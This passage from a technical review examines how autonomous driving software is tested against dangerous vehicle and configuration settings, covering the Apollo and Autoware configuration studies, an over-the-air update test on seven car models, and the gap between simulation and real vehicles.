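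ConfVE's advantage came mostly from Apollo, where it found 1,492 unique violations and pairwise testing found 1,135. On Autoware, ConfVE found 326, ConfVD found 304 and pairwise testing found 292. With only three repetitions, differences that small could be due to chance.

Collisions make up about 1% of the violations. Chen and colleagues explain that collisions depend more on the scenario than other violations do, and that in some scenarios the car never meets another road user. The results are therefore good evidence that settings can make these systems drive badly or stop working, but much weaker evidence about how often settings cause crashes.

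### Two options and their effects

Apollo's planner penalizes acceleration when it compares possible trajectories, and the option `accel_penalty` sets how heavily. The default is 1.0. In one test, ConfVE raised it to 8,988.8, which led the planner to choose very slow trajectories. The car began a lane change at extremely low speed and spent too long on the line between the lanes, where faster traffic could run into it.

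This shows that changing an option can make the vehicle drive dangerously, but not how far the value has to move. The danger might start at 5 or at 5,000. A tester could find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range on a logarithmic scale. Ten more runs would narrow it to within 1% if the danger rises steadily with the value.

In the second example, *ROCAS* traced an accident to a single option. Apollo treats other road users as stationary if their speed is below `still_obstacle_speed_threshold`. The threshold was 0.99 m/s and another car was moving at 0.98 m/s, so Apollo predicted that the car would stay where it was, and the two collided. With the threshold lowered to 0.50 m/s, Apollo treated the car as moving and avoided the collision.

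In this case the original value was dangerous, and a small change made the drive safe. A search that uses the default configuration as its reference can miss such problems. ConfVE, for example, ignores violations that already occur with the defaults. Changing an option to fix one accident could cause others, so *ROCAS* tested its changed configurations in 200 slightly altered drives. Every changed configuration completed more drives successfully than the original settings did.

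### Why a small change is harder to define

For a car, 5% less brake force is easy to picture. Software options have no common scale. *Tuning ROS 2 for Energy-Efficient Navigation* (2026) defines the set of all configurations of a robot's software as

$$C = D_1 \times D_2 \times \dots \times D_n,$$

where $D_i$ contains the permitted values of option $i$. That may be two values for a switch or a whole interval for a number. The definition establishes which configurations exist but not which ones are close together. A switch cannot change by 5%, and a number whose default is zero has no relative change.

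*ROCAS* measures the size of a change by counting the changed options and adding the amount by which each value changed. Lowering the speed threshold from 0.99 to 0.50 gives $1 + 0.49 = 1.49$, and flipping a switch gives $1 + 1 = 2$. Another repair in the same study raised Apollo's minimum overtaking distance from 10 to 40 metres, which gives $1 + 30 = 31$. The same repair would give 1.03 if the software stored that distance in kilometres.

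Options can also depend on one another. A number may have no effect until a switch turns on the feature that uses it, and a minimum has to stay below the corresponding maximum. Mass and brake force also interact physically, but their combined effect usually changes gradually. If a failure requires both flipping a switch and changing a number, the first change may make no visible difference, so the search may discard it.

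A bad setting is easier to fix than a worn tyre, because an operator can restore it in minutes without replacing any parts. But a wrong value in a software update can reach every car in a fleet at once, unlike tyre wear. Settings also don't wear, so they have no obvious equivalent to the normal variation that helps to scale mechanical changes. A more useful scale might be the mistakes people make, such as a misplaced decimal point, which changes a value by a factor of ten.

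### Is a bad setting the user's fault?

Chen and colleagues argue that the software should prevent improper values from making the car misbehave, even when someone enters 8,988.8 where the default is 1.0. Engineers have to adjust the options for their own vehicles, but the valid ranges are mostly undocumented and the code rarely checks them. Values within the valid range can also cause bad driving.

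They also cite an earlier study in which incorrect configurations caused 27.25% of the bugs in Apollo and Autoware. In that study, configuration caused 97.5% of build failures, so many of these bugs stopped the software from being built and could not have affected a car on the road. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,331 repairs to the two systems. Changes to configuration and environment options made up 7.3% of the repair patterns, compared with 22.9% for improvements to path planning. The study included only repairs that touched a single file, so it would have missed any that changed a setting and the code together.

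The car may run with the wrong value even if the user set the right one. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) covers programs built on the Robot Operating System, the framework Autoware uses. It describes seven bugs in how programs handle parameters, which can stop an update from taking effect or make the program read a different value from the one in the file.

The answer to the objection therefore depends on the value that caused the failure. A failure at 8,988.8 mainly shows that the software needs a range check, which is easy to add. A failure at 1.5 would point to a fault in the planner or a default with too little margin. The total of 1,818 does not separate these cases, so a size-of-change objective like SafeVar's would help most here.

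Later work from the same group has improved the tools for this kind of search. The Autoware Foundation's *Advancing Software Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes an analyser that checks recorded Autoware drives for the nine types of violation, and a program that helps developers standardise configuration files. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded the messages between modules and used them to rerun the planning module on its own. This reproduced the same 658 collision failures every time and took 44% to 78% less time than repeating the full drives. This method would be harder to use to test changed options, because once the car takes a different path, the recorded messages no longer match what its sensors would detect.

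### When the stored car no longer matches the real one

Some options describe the car itself, and for these a physical change to the car can have the same effect as a wrong setting. The sample file in Autoware's documentation gives a wheelbase of 2.79 metres, a front overhang of 1 metre, a wheel radius of 0.383 metres and a maximum steering angle of 0.70 radians (40 degrees). Developers have to replace these values with their own. A separate file describes the simulated car, including its acceleration limit and steering delay, so a tester can change the simulated car without changing the dimensions the software uses.

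According to Autoware's *Vehicle dimensions*, the planner calculates where the centre of the rear axle should go, and the controller tries to keep it there. With the sample values, the front of the car is 3.79 metres ahead of that point. If a developer uses the same file for a car with a 3-metre wheelbase and the same front overhang, the real front is 4 metres ahead, and every stop leaves 21 centimetres less room than the software calculates. Feedback doesn't correct this error, because the rear axle still reaches its planned position.

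A settings file that was correct can become wrong as the tyres wear. Autoware uses the wheel radius mainly for dead reckoning, which estimates the distance travelled from the turning of the wheels. If the tyres lose 8 millimetres of tread, the estimate is 102.1 metres for every 100 metres the car travels. Other sensors can correct the position, but the stored radius remains wrong until someone updates it.

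*Vehicle Calibration Configs* lists the files that Apollo normally needs for each car, including its vehicle parameters, a calibration table for the controller and the sensor settings. Apollo's *How to use a different vehicle* tells developers to create a folder modelled on an example car, update the values if needed and select the new vehicle from a menu. A developer could forget to update one of the copied values, and an operator could pick the wrong car.

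Some vehicle descriptions include more than dimensions. Huawei Cloud's *Vehicle车辆标定文件模板* (2024), a template for vehicle calibration files, has entries for mass, centre of gravity and maximum deceleration. A single stored mass cannot be right for both an empty car and one carrying five people.

The direction of the error matters, as a variation on the braking example shows. Suppose the software can detect obstacles up to 20 metres ahead. It sets the highest speed from which it calculates the vehicle can stop within 18 metres, allowing for the 0.2-second delay before the brakes take hold. An obstacle then appears 20 metres ahead.

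| Stored deceleration | Actual deceleration | Speed chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 15.4 m/s | Stops with 2.0 m to spare |
| 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 15.4 m/s | Hits the obstacle at 6.0 m/s |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 13.5 m/s | Stops with 5.8 m to spare |
| 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 13.5 m/s | Stops with 2.0 m to spare |

The car with weaker brakes is as safe as the original if the software's stored value for braking ability is accurate. It crashes only when that value overstates how well the car can brake, while understating it just makes the car slower.

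A tester who changes the physical car has to decide whether to change the software's stored description of it as well. Changing only the car represents wear, extra load or a forgotten update. Changing both represents a manufacturer installing the software in another model and entering the correct description. A change that makes the system unsafe in the first test could be safe in the second, so a study should report which test it ran.

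## One set of driver assistance software tested on seven car models

Carmakers increasingly update driving software wirelessly, so one change can reach several models at once. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) studies which tests to rerun after such an update. (A cyber-physical system, or CPS, is a machine controlled by software.) The paper's method, CRISP, ranks and selects existing tests and does not search for dangerous cars. But the researchers ran every test on seven car models, so their results also give evidence of how much the car matters.

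### Seven cars, 22 scenarios and two functions

The driver assistance software combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, with lane keeping, which steers the car along its lane. Bombarda and colleagues started from MathWorks' *Lane Following Control with Sensor Fusion and Lane Detection*, an example model for Simulink, and gave it the properties of seven cars from four manufacturers.

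| Car | Mass (kg) | Yaw inertia (kg m²) | Wheelbase (m) | Strongest acceleration (m/s²) | Strongest braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City car 1 | 1,181 | 1,919 | 2.55 | 2.89 | 11.63 |
| Compact SUV | 1,270 | 2,890 | 2.55 | 2.67 | 10.57 |
| City car 2 | 1,055 | 1,393 | 2.30 | 2.00 | 9.37 |
| Saloon 1 | 1,422 | 2,875 | 2.84 | 3.56 | 6.00 |
| Pickup truck | 2,062 | 7,859 | 3.26 | 3.52 | 9.30 |
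| Sports car | 1,772 | 3,499 | 2.80 | 7.94 | 9.80 |
| Saloon 2 | 1,580 | 3,344 | 2.80 | 3.91 | 11.30 |

Of the 22 driving scenarios, seven came with the original model and three are new, each stressing one aspect of the system. The other 12 copy stretches of real roads, mostly fast ones, such as the A4 near Bergamo. Testing both functions, cruise control and lane keeping, on all seven cars in every scenario would take 308 tests. Bombarda and colleagues kept 224, leaving out, for example, lane keeping on straight roads, where it has little to do. The remaining tests cover 19 scenarios for cruise control and 13 for lane keeping, each with all seven cars.

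A cruise control test fails if the distance to the vehicle ahead ever drops below 20 metres. A lane keeping test fails if the car strays more than one metre from the centre of its lane. A collision ends the simulation and also counts as a failure.

All 224 tests passed with the original software. The pickup is almost twice as heavy as the second city car and its wheelbase is nearly a metre longer, so these differences are far larger than the small changes SafeVar searches for. However, the controller in the MathWorks example never requests more than 3 m/s² of deceleration, and all seven cars can brake at least twice as hard. If Bombarda and colleagues kept that limit, the differences in maximum braking could not have affected any run.

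They do not report whether they kept it, or whether they gave the controller each car's specifications. The controller repeatedly predicts the car's motion over the next three seconds and chooses the acceleration and steering that give the best result. According to MathWorks' *Path Following Control System*, that prediction can use the car's mass, yaw inertia and the distances from its centre of gravity to the axles, all of which differ between the seven cars. The tests were harder for the controller if the team used the same values for every car.

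### Five updates that made tests fail

Bombarda and colleagues then applied five updates, one at a time, and reran the tests for the function concerned.

| Update | Change to the software | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cruise control can use only 10% of its braking force | 46 of 133 |
| 2 | Cruise control keeps a distance of 10 metres instead of 20 and brakes less hard | 23 of 133 |
| 3 | Lane keeping can use only 10% of its steering range | 33 of 91 |
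| 4 | The controller predicts 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 |
| 5 | The controller receives only a tenth of the road's actual curvature | 7 of 91 |

No manufacturer would release most of these changes on purpose, so they are better seen as stand-ins for serious mistakes. With the first change, which cut braking force to a tenth, 87 of the 133 tests still passed. Many of the scenarios evidently need very little braking, so they are poor tests of whether a car's brakes matter.

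Some failures of update 2 are also failures by definition, because the update permits a distance that the requirement forbids. Not every test fails, because the target distance in the MathWorks controller grows with speed. The target is 10 metres only when the car is standing still, so a car on a fast road can easily stay more than 20 metres behind the car ahead.

### Running the closest calls first

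After each software update, CRISP reruns the tests in order of their margin, which is how close each test came to breaking a requirement with the original software. The tests with the smallest margins run first. For cruise control, the margin is the smallest distance to the vehicle ahead minus 20 metres, so a run whose smallest distance was 25 metres has a margin of 5 metres. CRISP reuses the original margins for every later update, so the ranking needs no further simulations.

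Bombarda and colleagues compared this order with five random orders and with AP-DISC, which first runs the tests whose signals showed short, abrupt peaks. They chose AP-DISC because of its results in Arrieta (2025), *An Empirical Evaluation of White-Box and Black-Box Test Case Prioritization Techniques*.

| Average over the five updates | CRISP | AP-DISC | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run until the first failure | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
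| Average percentage of faults detected (APFD) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

APFD is higher when failures come earlier in the order. A random order scores about 0.5, and a perfect order would average 0.88 here, because even the best order needs 46 tests to show 46 failures. CRISP's score is therefore a little over 60% of the way from random to perfect. Its lead over AP-DISC is small, and it scored lower than AP-DISC on updates 4 and 5. AP-DISC was the better choice for an engineer who stops testing at the first failure and repairs the update.

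CRISP did worst on update 2, where it needed nine tests to find a failure, while the random orders needed only 2.8 on average. With 23 failures among 133 tests, a random order should need 5.6 on average, so the random orders were lucky, but nine is still poor. Bombarda and colleagues attribute the poor result to the size of the change, which weakened the link between the old margins and the new behaviour. Another possible cause is that cars often have similar margins in the same scenario. Ranking by margin can then place one scenario's tests on all seven cars before any other scenario, and if the update does no harm in that scenario, seven tests are wasted. Alternating between scenarios would avoid this.

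### Letting one car stand for seven

CRISP can also skip tests. For each scenario $s$, it calculates the difference between the largest and smallest margins among the seven cars,

$$\Delta(s) = \max_t f(t) - \min_t f(t),$$

where $f(t)$ is the margin of test $t$. If $\Delta(s)$ is no larger than a threshold $\theta$, CRISP runs only the car with the smallest margin and assumes that the other six would have the same result. Otherwise it runs all seven. On the Pacific Coast Highway, for instance, the margins differ by only 0.94. With a threshold of 5, CRISP runs the pickup and skips the other six cars.

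Low thresholds saved time without missing any failures for cruise control, but Bombarda and colleagues found no threshold that did so for lane keeping. With the highest thresholds, CRISP still caught 78.8% of failures on average, but this ranged from 100% for update 5 to 32% for update 4.

The time saved is harder to establish because the reported figures conflict. Bombarda and colleagues write that the highest thresholds leave one car per scenario and that all tests take about equally long. CRISP would then run 19 of the 133 cruise control tests and 13 of the 91 lane keeping tests, which should save 86% of the time for each function. But they report savings of only 26% (about four hours) for cruise control and 30% (about three hours) for lane keeping. They also give 59 hours for the full set of tests, although their times for the two functions add up to about 24. The failure counts do not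 depend on these times.

The counting method is generous in one respect, because if the chosen car fails, CRISP counts the failures of the other six as found but applies no penalty for cars that would have passed. An engineer could therefore hold back an update from models on which it works.

### Where the cars disagreed

Bombarda and colleagues do not publish results for each car, but their totals prove that the same updated software failed on some cars and passed on others in the same scenario. A failure is missed when the car chosen by CRISP passes but another car fails. At most six of the seven cars can have missed failures in one scenario, so the 17 failures missed for update 4 must come from at least three scenarios. The remaining eight failures come from other scenarios. If all seven cars had failed in each of those, the total would be a multiple of seven, so at least one car must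 have passed in at least one of them.

| Update | Failures | Missed with the highest threshold | Scenarios in which the cars disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 7 | at least 3 of 19 |
| 2 | 23 | 1 | at least 2 of 19 |
| 3 | 33 | 6 | at least 2 of 13 |
| 4 | 25 | 17 | at least 4 of 13 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | none |

With update 5, all seven cars failed in the same scenario and passed in all the others. Update 4, by contrast, failed mostly on cars that had originally done better than the one that passed.

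Bombarda and colleagues do not report which cars failed, in which scenarios, or which properties caused the failures. They conclude only that lane keeping was more sensitive than cruise control to differences between vehicles and scenarios.

The wheelbase could matter because, at the same steering angle, a car with a longer wheelbase turns less sharply. The MathWorks controller can turn the front wheels by up to 0.26 radians (15 degrees), and update 3 would reduce this to 0.026 radians if the team kept that limit. If tyre slip is ignored, the second city car could then follow a bend with a radius of 88 metres, while the pickup would need a radius of at least 125 metres. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the city car would stay on course and the pickup would run wide. With the full steering range, both could follow the bend easily.

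How quickly the cars respond to steering may explain the results for update 4. Each prediction step in the MathWorks model is 0.1 seconds, so at 30 m/s the update would shorten the controller's prediction from 90 metres of road to 21. A car that is slow to turn in needs to start steering earlier, so it may lose more from the shorter prediction. Its original margin would not show this, because the longer prediction had been compensating for the slow response. A margin in metres measures how close a run came to failing, not how small a change would make it fail.

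### A list of models or a continuous range

A manufacturer can test every car on a list of real models, which is an advantage over SafeVar's continuous search. Once all seven have been tested, the search can't have missed a model on the list, and any failure concerns a car that someone actually drives.

However, the list in this study is not entirely real. All seven cars have their centre of gravity exactly midway between the axles. For four of them, the yaw inertia is within 1% of the product of the mass and the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles. That product is a common approximation of yaw inertia, so those four inertia values may be estimates.

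Testing a list of models also leaves gaps between them. Four passengers of 75 kg each would raise the second city car's mass to 1,355 kg, making it heavier than the first city car or the compact SUV. If its brakes limit how hard it can slow down, its maximum deceleration would fall from 9.37 to 7.30 m/s². No car on the list combines that mass with that deceleration, although the loaded car is the same model as one that passed every test.

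A continuous search can include the loaded car, as well as worn brakes and tyres. But if it varies each property independently across the range in the table, it can also produce impossible cars, such as one with the pickup's mass and the city car's wheelbase. These cars can still help testers find the cause of a failure. For example, if the pickup fails where the city car passes, a tester can change only the simulated city car's wheelbase to match the pickup's and repeat the run.

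Real products can support many more than seven car models. Comma.ai sells a device that runs its driver assistance software, openpilot, on existing cars, and its *Supported Cars* list has 332 entries. What the software can do varies by car. Lane centring works from 9 mph on a 2017–18 Chrysler Pacifica but only from 39 mph on the 2019–20 version. According to comma.ai's *openpilot supports 325+ vehicles* (2026), some models, including the Acura RDX, may be unable to take tight turns on their own.

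Software versions multiply the amount of testing again. Counting the original version of each function, the two cruise control updates and three lane keeping updates make 12 combinations. The table uses the study's 32 pairings of a scenario with a function and the 59 hours it reports for 224 tests.

| Cars | Software versions | Runs | Time on one computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 224 | 59 hours |
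| 7 | 12 | 2,688 | 30 days |
| 332 | 1 | 10,624 | 117 days |
| 332 | 12 | 127,488 | 3.8 years |
| 729 | 12 | 279,936 | 8.4 years |

The last row represents a coarse version of the continuous space, with three values for each of six vehicle properties. Even the list of real models soon becomes too long to test in full unless the tests are split across many computers. If owners could install five updates independently, there would be 32 versions instead of 12.

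A manufacturer could also combine the two approaches by testing every model as delivered and then searching for small changes from each one. Each model needs its own search because a product line has no single original setting, as Lee and colleagues' work on multi-product lines implied. The search could keep the wheelbase fixed and vary only what changes during a car's life, such as load, brakes and tyres. The margins from the first round of tests would help the manufacturer decide where to begin, but after update 4 it would be unwise to search only around the car with the smallest margin.

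## Whether dangerous settings found in simulation are real

The dangerous vehicle settings described so far have been shown to be dangerous only in simulation. A search looks for any setting that makes the simulated run end badly, so it may exploit an error in the tyre model as readily as a weakness in the driving software. It may also propose settings that no car on the road will have. Practitioners surveyed by Song and colleagues took the problem seriously. When five of them at a car company rated 12 open questions about testing, the credibility of simulation and its gap to reality scored 4.20 out of 5. Only two questions, both about systems built as one neural network, scored higher.

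### The same tests in two simulators

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) repeated the earlier search for dangerous pedestrian crossings with the warning system PeVi. They connected the same PeVi model to two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and made the scenes as alike as they could, with a straight road and no buildings. In each simulator, they ran NSGA-II 40 times with the same five variables, for 150 minutes per run. Each run returned ten scenarios, which gave 400 per simulator.

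All 800 scenarios ended in a collision or a near miss, and PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios. Borg and colleagues then ran each set in the other simulator.

| | Found in PreScan, rerun in Pro-SiVIC | Found in Pro-SiVIC, rerun in PreScan |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian missed in the original run | 229 | 236 |
| Missed again in the rerun | 78 | 212 |
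| Detected in the rerun | 45 | 0 |
| No longer a near miss in the rerun | 106 | 24 |

Two thirds of the failures found in PreScan did not occur in Pro-SiVIC, while 90% of those found in Pro-SiVIC also occurred in PreScan. A tester with only one simulator could not have known whether most of the failures it found would also occur in the other.

The apparent causes of failure also differed between the simulators. In PreScan, 181 of the 229 failures involved a car driving faster than 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, most failures depended on the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only consistent finding was that PeVi always failed when the car drove at 72 km/h or more. If a search over vehicle characteristics had the same problem, it might attribute failures to the brakes in one simulator and to the tyres in another.

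Time to collision was the least consistent search objective, changing by more than 3.5 seconds in 195 of the 400 scenarios moved from Pro-SiVIC to PreScan. PeVi receives this value from a simulated sensor, and a value of 4 seconds can mean that the sensor did not detect the pedestrian. The smallest distance between car and pedestrian was more consistent, but it still differed by at least 5 metres in 59 of those scenarios. Borg and colleagues therefore recommend objectives that depend as little as possible on a simulator's sensor models. The remaining gap and the impact speed meet that condition if the tester computes them from the vehicles' true positions.

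PeVi only warns the driver, so the car never braked in these tests. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how much simulators differ in how they model brakes and tyres, which matter most when the car itself changes.

### Simple and detailed simulators

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (*SimFusion*, 2026) compared simulators that differ more widely. They ran 592 scenarios with two driving systems, Autoware Mini and the motion planner FrenetiX, each in a simple and a detailed simulator. The simple simulators don't simulate sensors, give the software exact obstacle positions and use simplified vehicle motion.

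The simple and detailed simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. That sounds reassuring, but they mostly agreed that a scenario was safe. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. Depending on the driving system and the simulator one starts from, between 6.5% and 25.4% of the failures in one simulator also occurred in the other. (The paper's text has the simple simulators missing failures more often than inventing them, but its precision and recall figures imply the reverse.)

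A search can make this much worse. In six searches for dangerous lane cut-ins, 3,675 tests in the simple simulator found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed.

SimFusion predicts where the two simulators will agree, uses the simple one there to save time, and uses the detailed one everywhere else. It found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator. However, it found only 17% to 22% more than a version that chose between the simulators at random, so much of the gain seems to come from mixing fast and slow runs. It also missed failures. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, using the detailed one, 20% failed in the emergency braking tests and 16% in the FrenetiX tests. Any of those missed failures could be the smallest dangerous change that the tester is looking for.

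### Runs that do not repeat

Identical runs in a simulator can also end differently. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and parallel computing among the causes. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning that the same test can pass once and fail the next time.

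A search for the smallest change is especially vulnerable to random variation between simulation runs. If barely changed cars crash in 1% of runs through random variation alone, and the search simulates 300 such cars once each, there is a 95% chance that at least one crashes. The search will then report that car as its best result because its change is so small.

Repeating the run would usually expose the error, but the tester should also repeat the original setting, because the unmodified car may crash just as often. ConfVE used ten repeats for the default software settings, but if a car crashes in 1% of runs, ten repeats have only about a 10% chance of including a crash.

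### How accurate the simulated car has to be

A modest error in the vehicle model can greatly alter the smallest change found to be dangerous. In the earlier braking example, the simulated car slows at 8 m/s² in its original setting and crashes if its braking falls below 6.62 m/s². The table shows the smallest dangerous changes for a real car whose braking is 5% weaker or 5% stronger than the simulated car's.

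| Real deceleration, original setting | Crash from added mass alone | Crash from lost brake force alone |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 m/s² | +14.8% | −12.9% |
| 8.0 m/s² | +20.9% | −17.3% |
| 8.4 m/s² | +26.9% | −21.2% |

A 5% error in braking thus moves the mass limit by about 6 percentage points, which is more than a quarter of its value. The relative effect is larger when the margin is smaller.

In *SceneFactory*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) fit a vehicle model by search. They wanted to simulate thousands of cars at once on a single graphics processor, which the built-in vehicle model of NVIDIA's simulator Isaac Sim did not allow, so they built a simpler car and adjusted 20 of its parameters until it moved like the built-in one. The built-in car drove 139 scripted manoeuvres to provide the reference motion. The search minimised the combined differences between the two cars in position, heading,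 speed, turning rate, wheel speed and steering angle, with extra weight on final position and speed.

The cross-entropy method draws sets of parameter values from bell curves, simulates each set, keeps the best quarter and centres the next curves on those. Twenty parameters are a lot to fit at once, so Zhu and colleagues split the work into five stages:

1. Engine and brake torque and the wheels, using 17 straight-line manoeuvres.
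2. Steering, suspension and damping, using 121 manoeuvres with turns.
3. Friction, using one drive across dry asphalt, wet asphalt and gravel.
4. All 20 parameters together, each within a narrow range around its current value.
5. The straight-line parameters again, within an even narrower range, so that the previous stage does not spoil the braking.

The whole process took 320 trials. The error on the straight-line manoeuvres was 5.29 after the first stage and 3.69 after the last.

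The fitted car is a copy of another simulated car, so it has that car's errors too. Even if it fits the original car well, it may respond wrongly to a change. Suppose the real car in the braking example has a mass of 1,500 kg and a brake force of 12,000 N, but the fit gives 1,800 kg and 14,400 N. Both cars slow at 8 m/s², so no braking test at that load can distinguish them. But with 350 kg of luggage, the real car hits the obstacle and the simulated one stops 20 centimetres short. A developer who plans to vary the load should therefore fit the model to runs with both an empty and a full car.

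SceneFactory's fitted suspension stiffness of 1,081 N/m suggests that this is a practical concern. Each corner of the car carries about 450 kg, which would compress a plain spring that soft by four metres, so something else in the model must be holding the car up. The value may reproduce the reference motion, but a tester could not assume that lowering it by 10% represents a 10% softer spring on a real car.

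Sideways grip is another example. The simplified tyres lack some of the forces that keep a real car from sliding, so Zhu and colleagues added an artificial force that opposes sideways motion. Its formula does not include friction, so a search that lowered tyre grip in this model might underestimate the danger in bends.

In Zhu and colleagues' model of wet roads, friction at 50 km/h on ordinary asphalt falls from 1.1 on a dry road to 0.86 under half a millimetre of water, and to practically zero under one millimetre. A search that varied water depth would easily find that drop, whether or not real tyres behave this way. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the friction model against measured braking.

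They also tested how much the vehicle model matters to the driving software. They trained one policy on a simplified car without suspension or sideways slip and another on the fitted car, then tested each policy on both cars.

| Trained on | Tested on | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified car | Simplified car | 100.0% | 3.4% |
| Simplified car | Fitted car | 47.3% | 14.7% |
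| Fitted car | Fitted car | 80.1% | 4.6% |
| Fitted car | Simplified car | 99.5% | 48.2% |

The policy trained on the fitted car reached its goals well with the simplified car, a result Zhu and colleagues emphasise, but its collision rate rose tenfold. A car could collide and still reach its goal because collisions did not end a run. Training with more detailed physics therefore did not make the policy safe in a simpler simulator.

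### Using a car model from vehicle engineering

Another approach is to simulate the vehicle with a program that engineers already use for chassis design. *EViDS* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) connects CARLA, which supplies the road, traffic and sensor data, to CarSim, which has detailed models of tyres and suspension. At each step, CarSim computes where the car is and where its four tyres touch the ground. EViDS then sends a ray downwards at each of these points in CARLA to find the height and friction of the surface, and returns both to CarSim. One wheel can therefore be on ice while the other three are on dry asphalt.

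The road data has to update at CarSim's fast rate, because otherwise a car could cross a small slippery patch between two updates. CARLA can redraw the scene and update its sensors less often.

To check the connection, Xiong and colleagues drove a simulated car over a patch where friction drops from 1.0 to 0.3 with the two programs linked, then repeated the drive in CarSim alone with the same road data. The root-mean-square difference between the paths was 0.137 metres. That is a good result for a link between two programs, but it is larger than the 0.125 metres the loaded car has to spare when it stops in the braking example. The test shows that the link works but doesn't show whether CarSim's car brakes like a real one. Xiong and colleagues used data from a real vehicle only to refine and evaluate an estimate of its sideslip, the angle between the direction a car points and the direction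 it travels.

*VehDyn* uses the same two programs to judge video world models, which are neural networks that generate a video of what happens next. Some developers hope to use them as driving simulators. The study reconstructed the car's motion from the videos of 12 such models and compared it with CarSim's. Ten came within 20% of the reference score for following the right path. None reached 92% of the reference score for dynamic consistency, which covers whether the motion is physically possible and whether it changes correctly with conditions such as speed and friction.

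One part of that score is the friction limit

$$\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2} \le \mu g,$$

where $a_x$ and $a_y$ are the accelerations along and across the car. The videos from one model, Epona, respected this limit in only 39% of frames, compared with 90% for the reference videos. The reference falls short of 100% even though it comes from CarSim, which suggests that reconstructing motion from video introduces errors of its own.

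In emergency braking, the models' typical speed error ranged from 1.4 to 9.1 m/s. The smallest of these errors is nearly as large as the impact speed in the braking example for a car with 10% more mass and 10% less brake force. World models are therefore not yet precise enough to find small dangerous changes to a car. Picture quality correlated only weakly with correct vehicle motion, so it is no reason to trust them more.

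### Which cars actually exist

Even with a perfect simulator, a search can find crashes at settings that no real car has. Mass is the easiest setting to limit to realistic values, because a tester can weigh the car and its manufacturer states a maximum. UN Regulation No. 152, on the approval of emergency braking systems in cars, sets its requirements at two masses, the mass in running order (roughly the empty car with a driver) and the maximum permitted mass. A crash caused by extra load within that range is therefore a failure under conditions that the regulation already treats as normal. Neither condition includes worn brakes, so the regulation does not address the combination of load and wear.

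A fixed percentage is a poor limit on added mass. Four passengers of 75 kg each add 28% to the mass of the lightest of the seven vehicles that Bombarda and colleagues tested, but only 15% to that of the heaviest, a pickup. A 20% limit would exclude this normal load for the lightest car and allow more than this load for the pickup.

Tyres can vary enough to cause the crash in the braking example, where friction must fall by 25%. The 20% loss assumed earlier for wear and pressure is too small on its own, as is the 17% difference between soft and hard tyres. But if the two effects multiply, a car tested on new soft tyres loses 34% of its grip when its owner later drives it on worn hard ones.

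Brake force is harder to bound because a car has no label stating how weak its brakes may become. Yet the importance of a critical setting can depend entirely on that limit. In the braking example, a crash requires 9.5% more mass and 9.5% less brake force. The extra mass is less than that of two passengers. Finding out whether brakes often lose that much force would require measurements on used cars, which a fleet operator could collect by recording a few hard stops at every service.

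Bounds on individual characteristics still allow unlikely combinations. A search can discourage these by measuring size with a formula that takes account of which characteristics usually change together. For mass and brake force, it is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{z_m^2 - 2\rho\, z_m z_F + z_F^2}{1-\rho^2}},$$

where $z_m$ and $z_F$ are the changes divided by their normal variation and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. In Bombarda and colleagues' seven cars, heavier models generally have stronger brakes. If we multiply each car's mass by its strongest deceleration to estimate its brake force, the correlation with mass is about 0.72. A car that is heavier by one unit of normal variation and has brakes stronger by one unit then has a distance of 1.08. If its brakes are weaker by one unit instead, the distance is 2.67.

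Seven cars are too few to establish a reliable correlation between weight and brake strength, and this correlation applies only when the software moves to another model. Adding luggage to a car does not strengthen its brakes, so a heavily loaded car with weak brakes is much less unusual than the formula implies. A tester needs one penalty for differences between models and another for changes to a single car over its life.

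### Checking a critical setting

Rerunning the most interesting results in a second simulator takes relatively little computing time, because the search has already reduced thousands of candidates to a short list. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) used two simulators during the search itself. Their method, MultiSim, looks for roads on which a lane-keeping system leaves its lane in both simulators, while trying to minimise the difference between the two results. They then ran a sample of the failures five times in each simulator that the search had not used, and counted a failure as valid only if it occurred every time.

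On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. The comparison favours MultiSim because its failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more. For one of the three lane-keeping systems, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair of simulators. The share of valid failures also depended on which pair was used. When MultiSim paired BeamNG with Donkey, 99% of failures were valid for one system and 98% for another, but only 25% for the third.

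Requiring a failure to occur every time would be too strict for vehicle settings. A car that crashes in half of all runs is unsafe, but it would meet this requirement only once in 32 attempts. Comparing the crash rates of the changed and original cars makes more sense.

Agreement between simulators is also weaker evidence when they share their physics. Udacity and Donkey are both built on the game engine Unity, while CARLA and Isaac Sim both use the physics engine PhysX. For a dangerous setting found in CARLA, a rerun in CarSim or BeamNG is therefore a more independent check than one in Isaac Sim.

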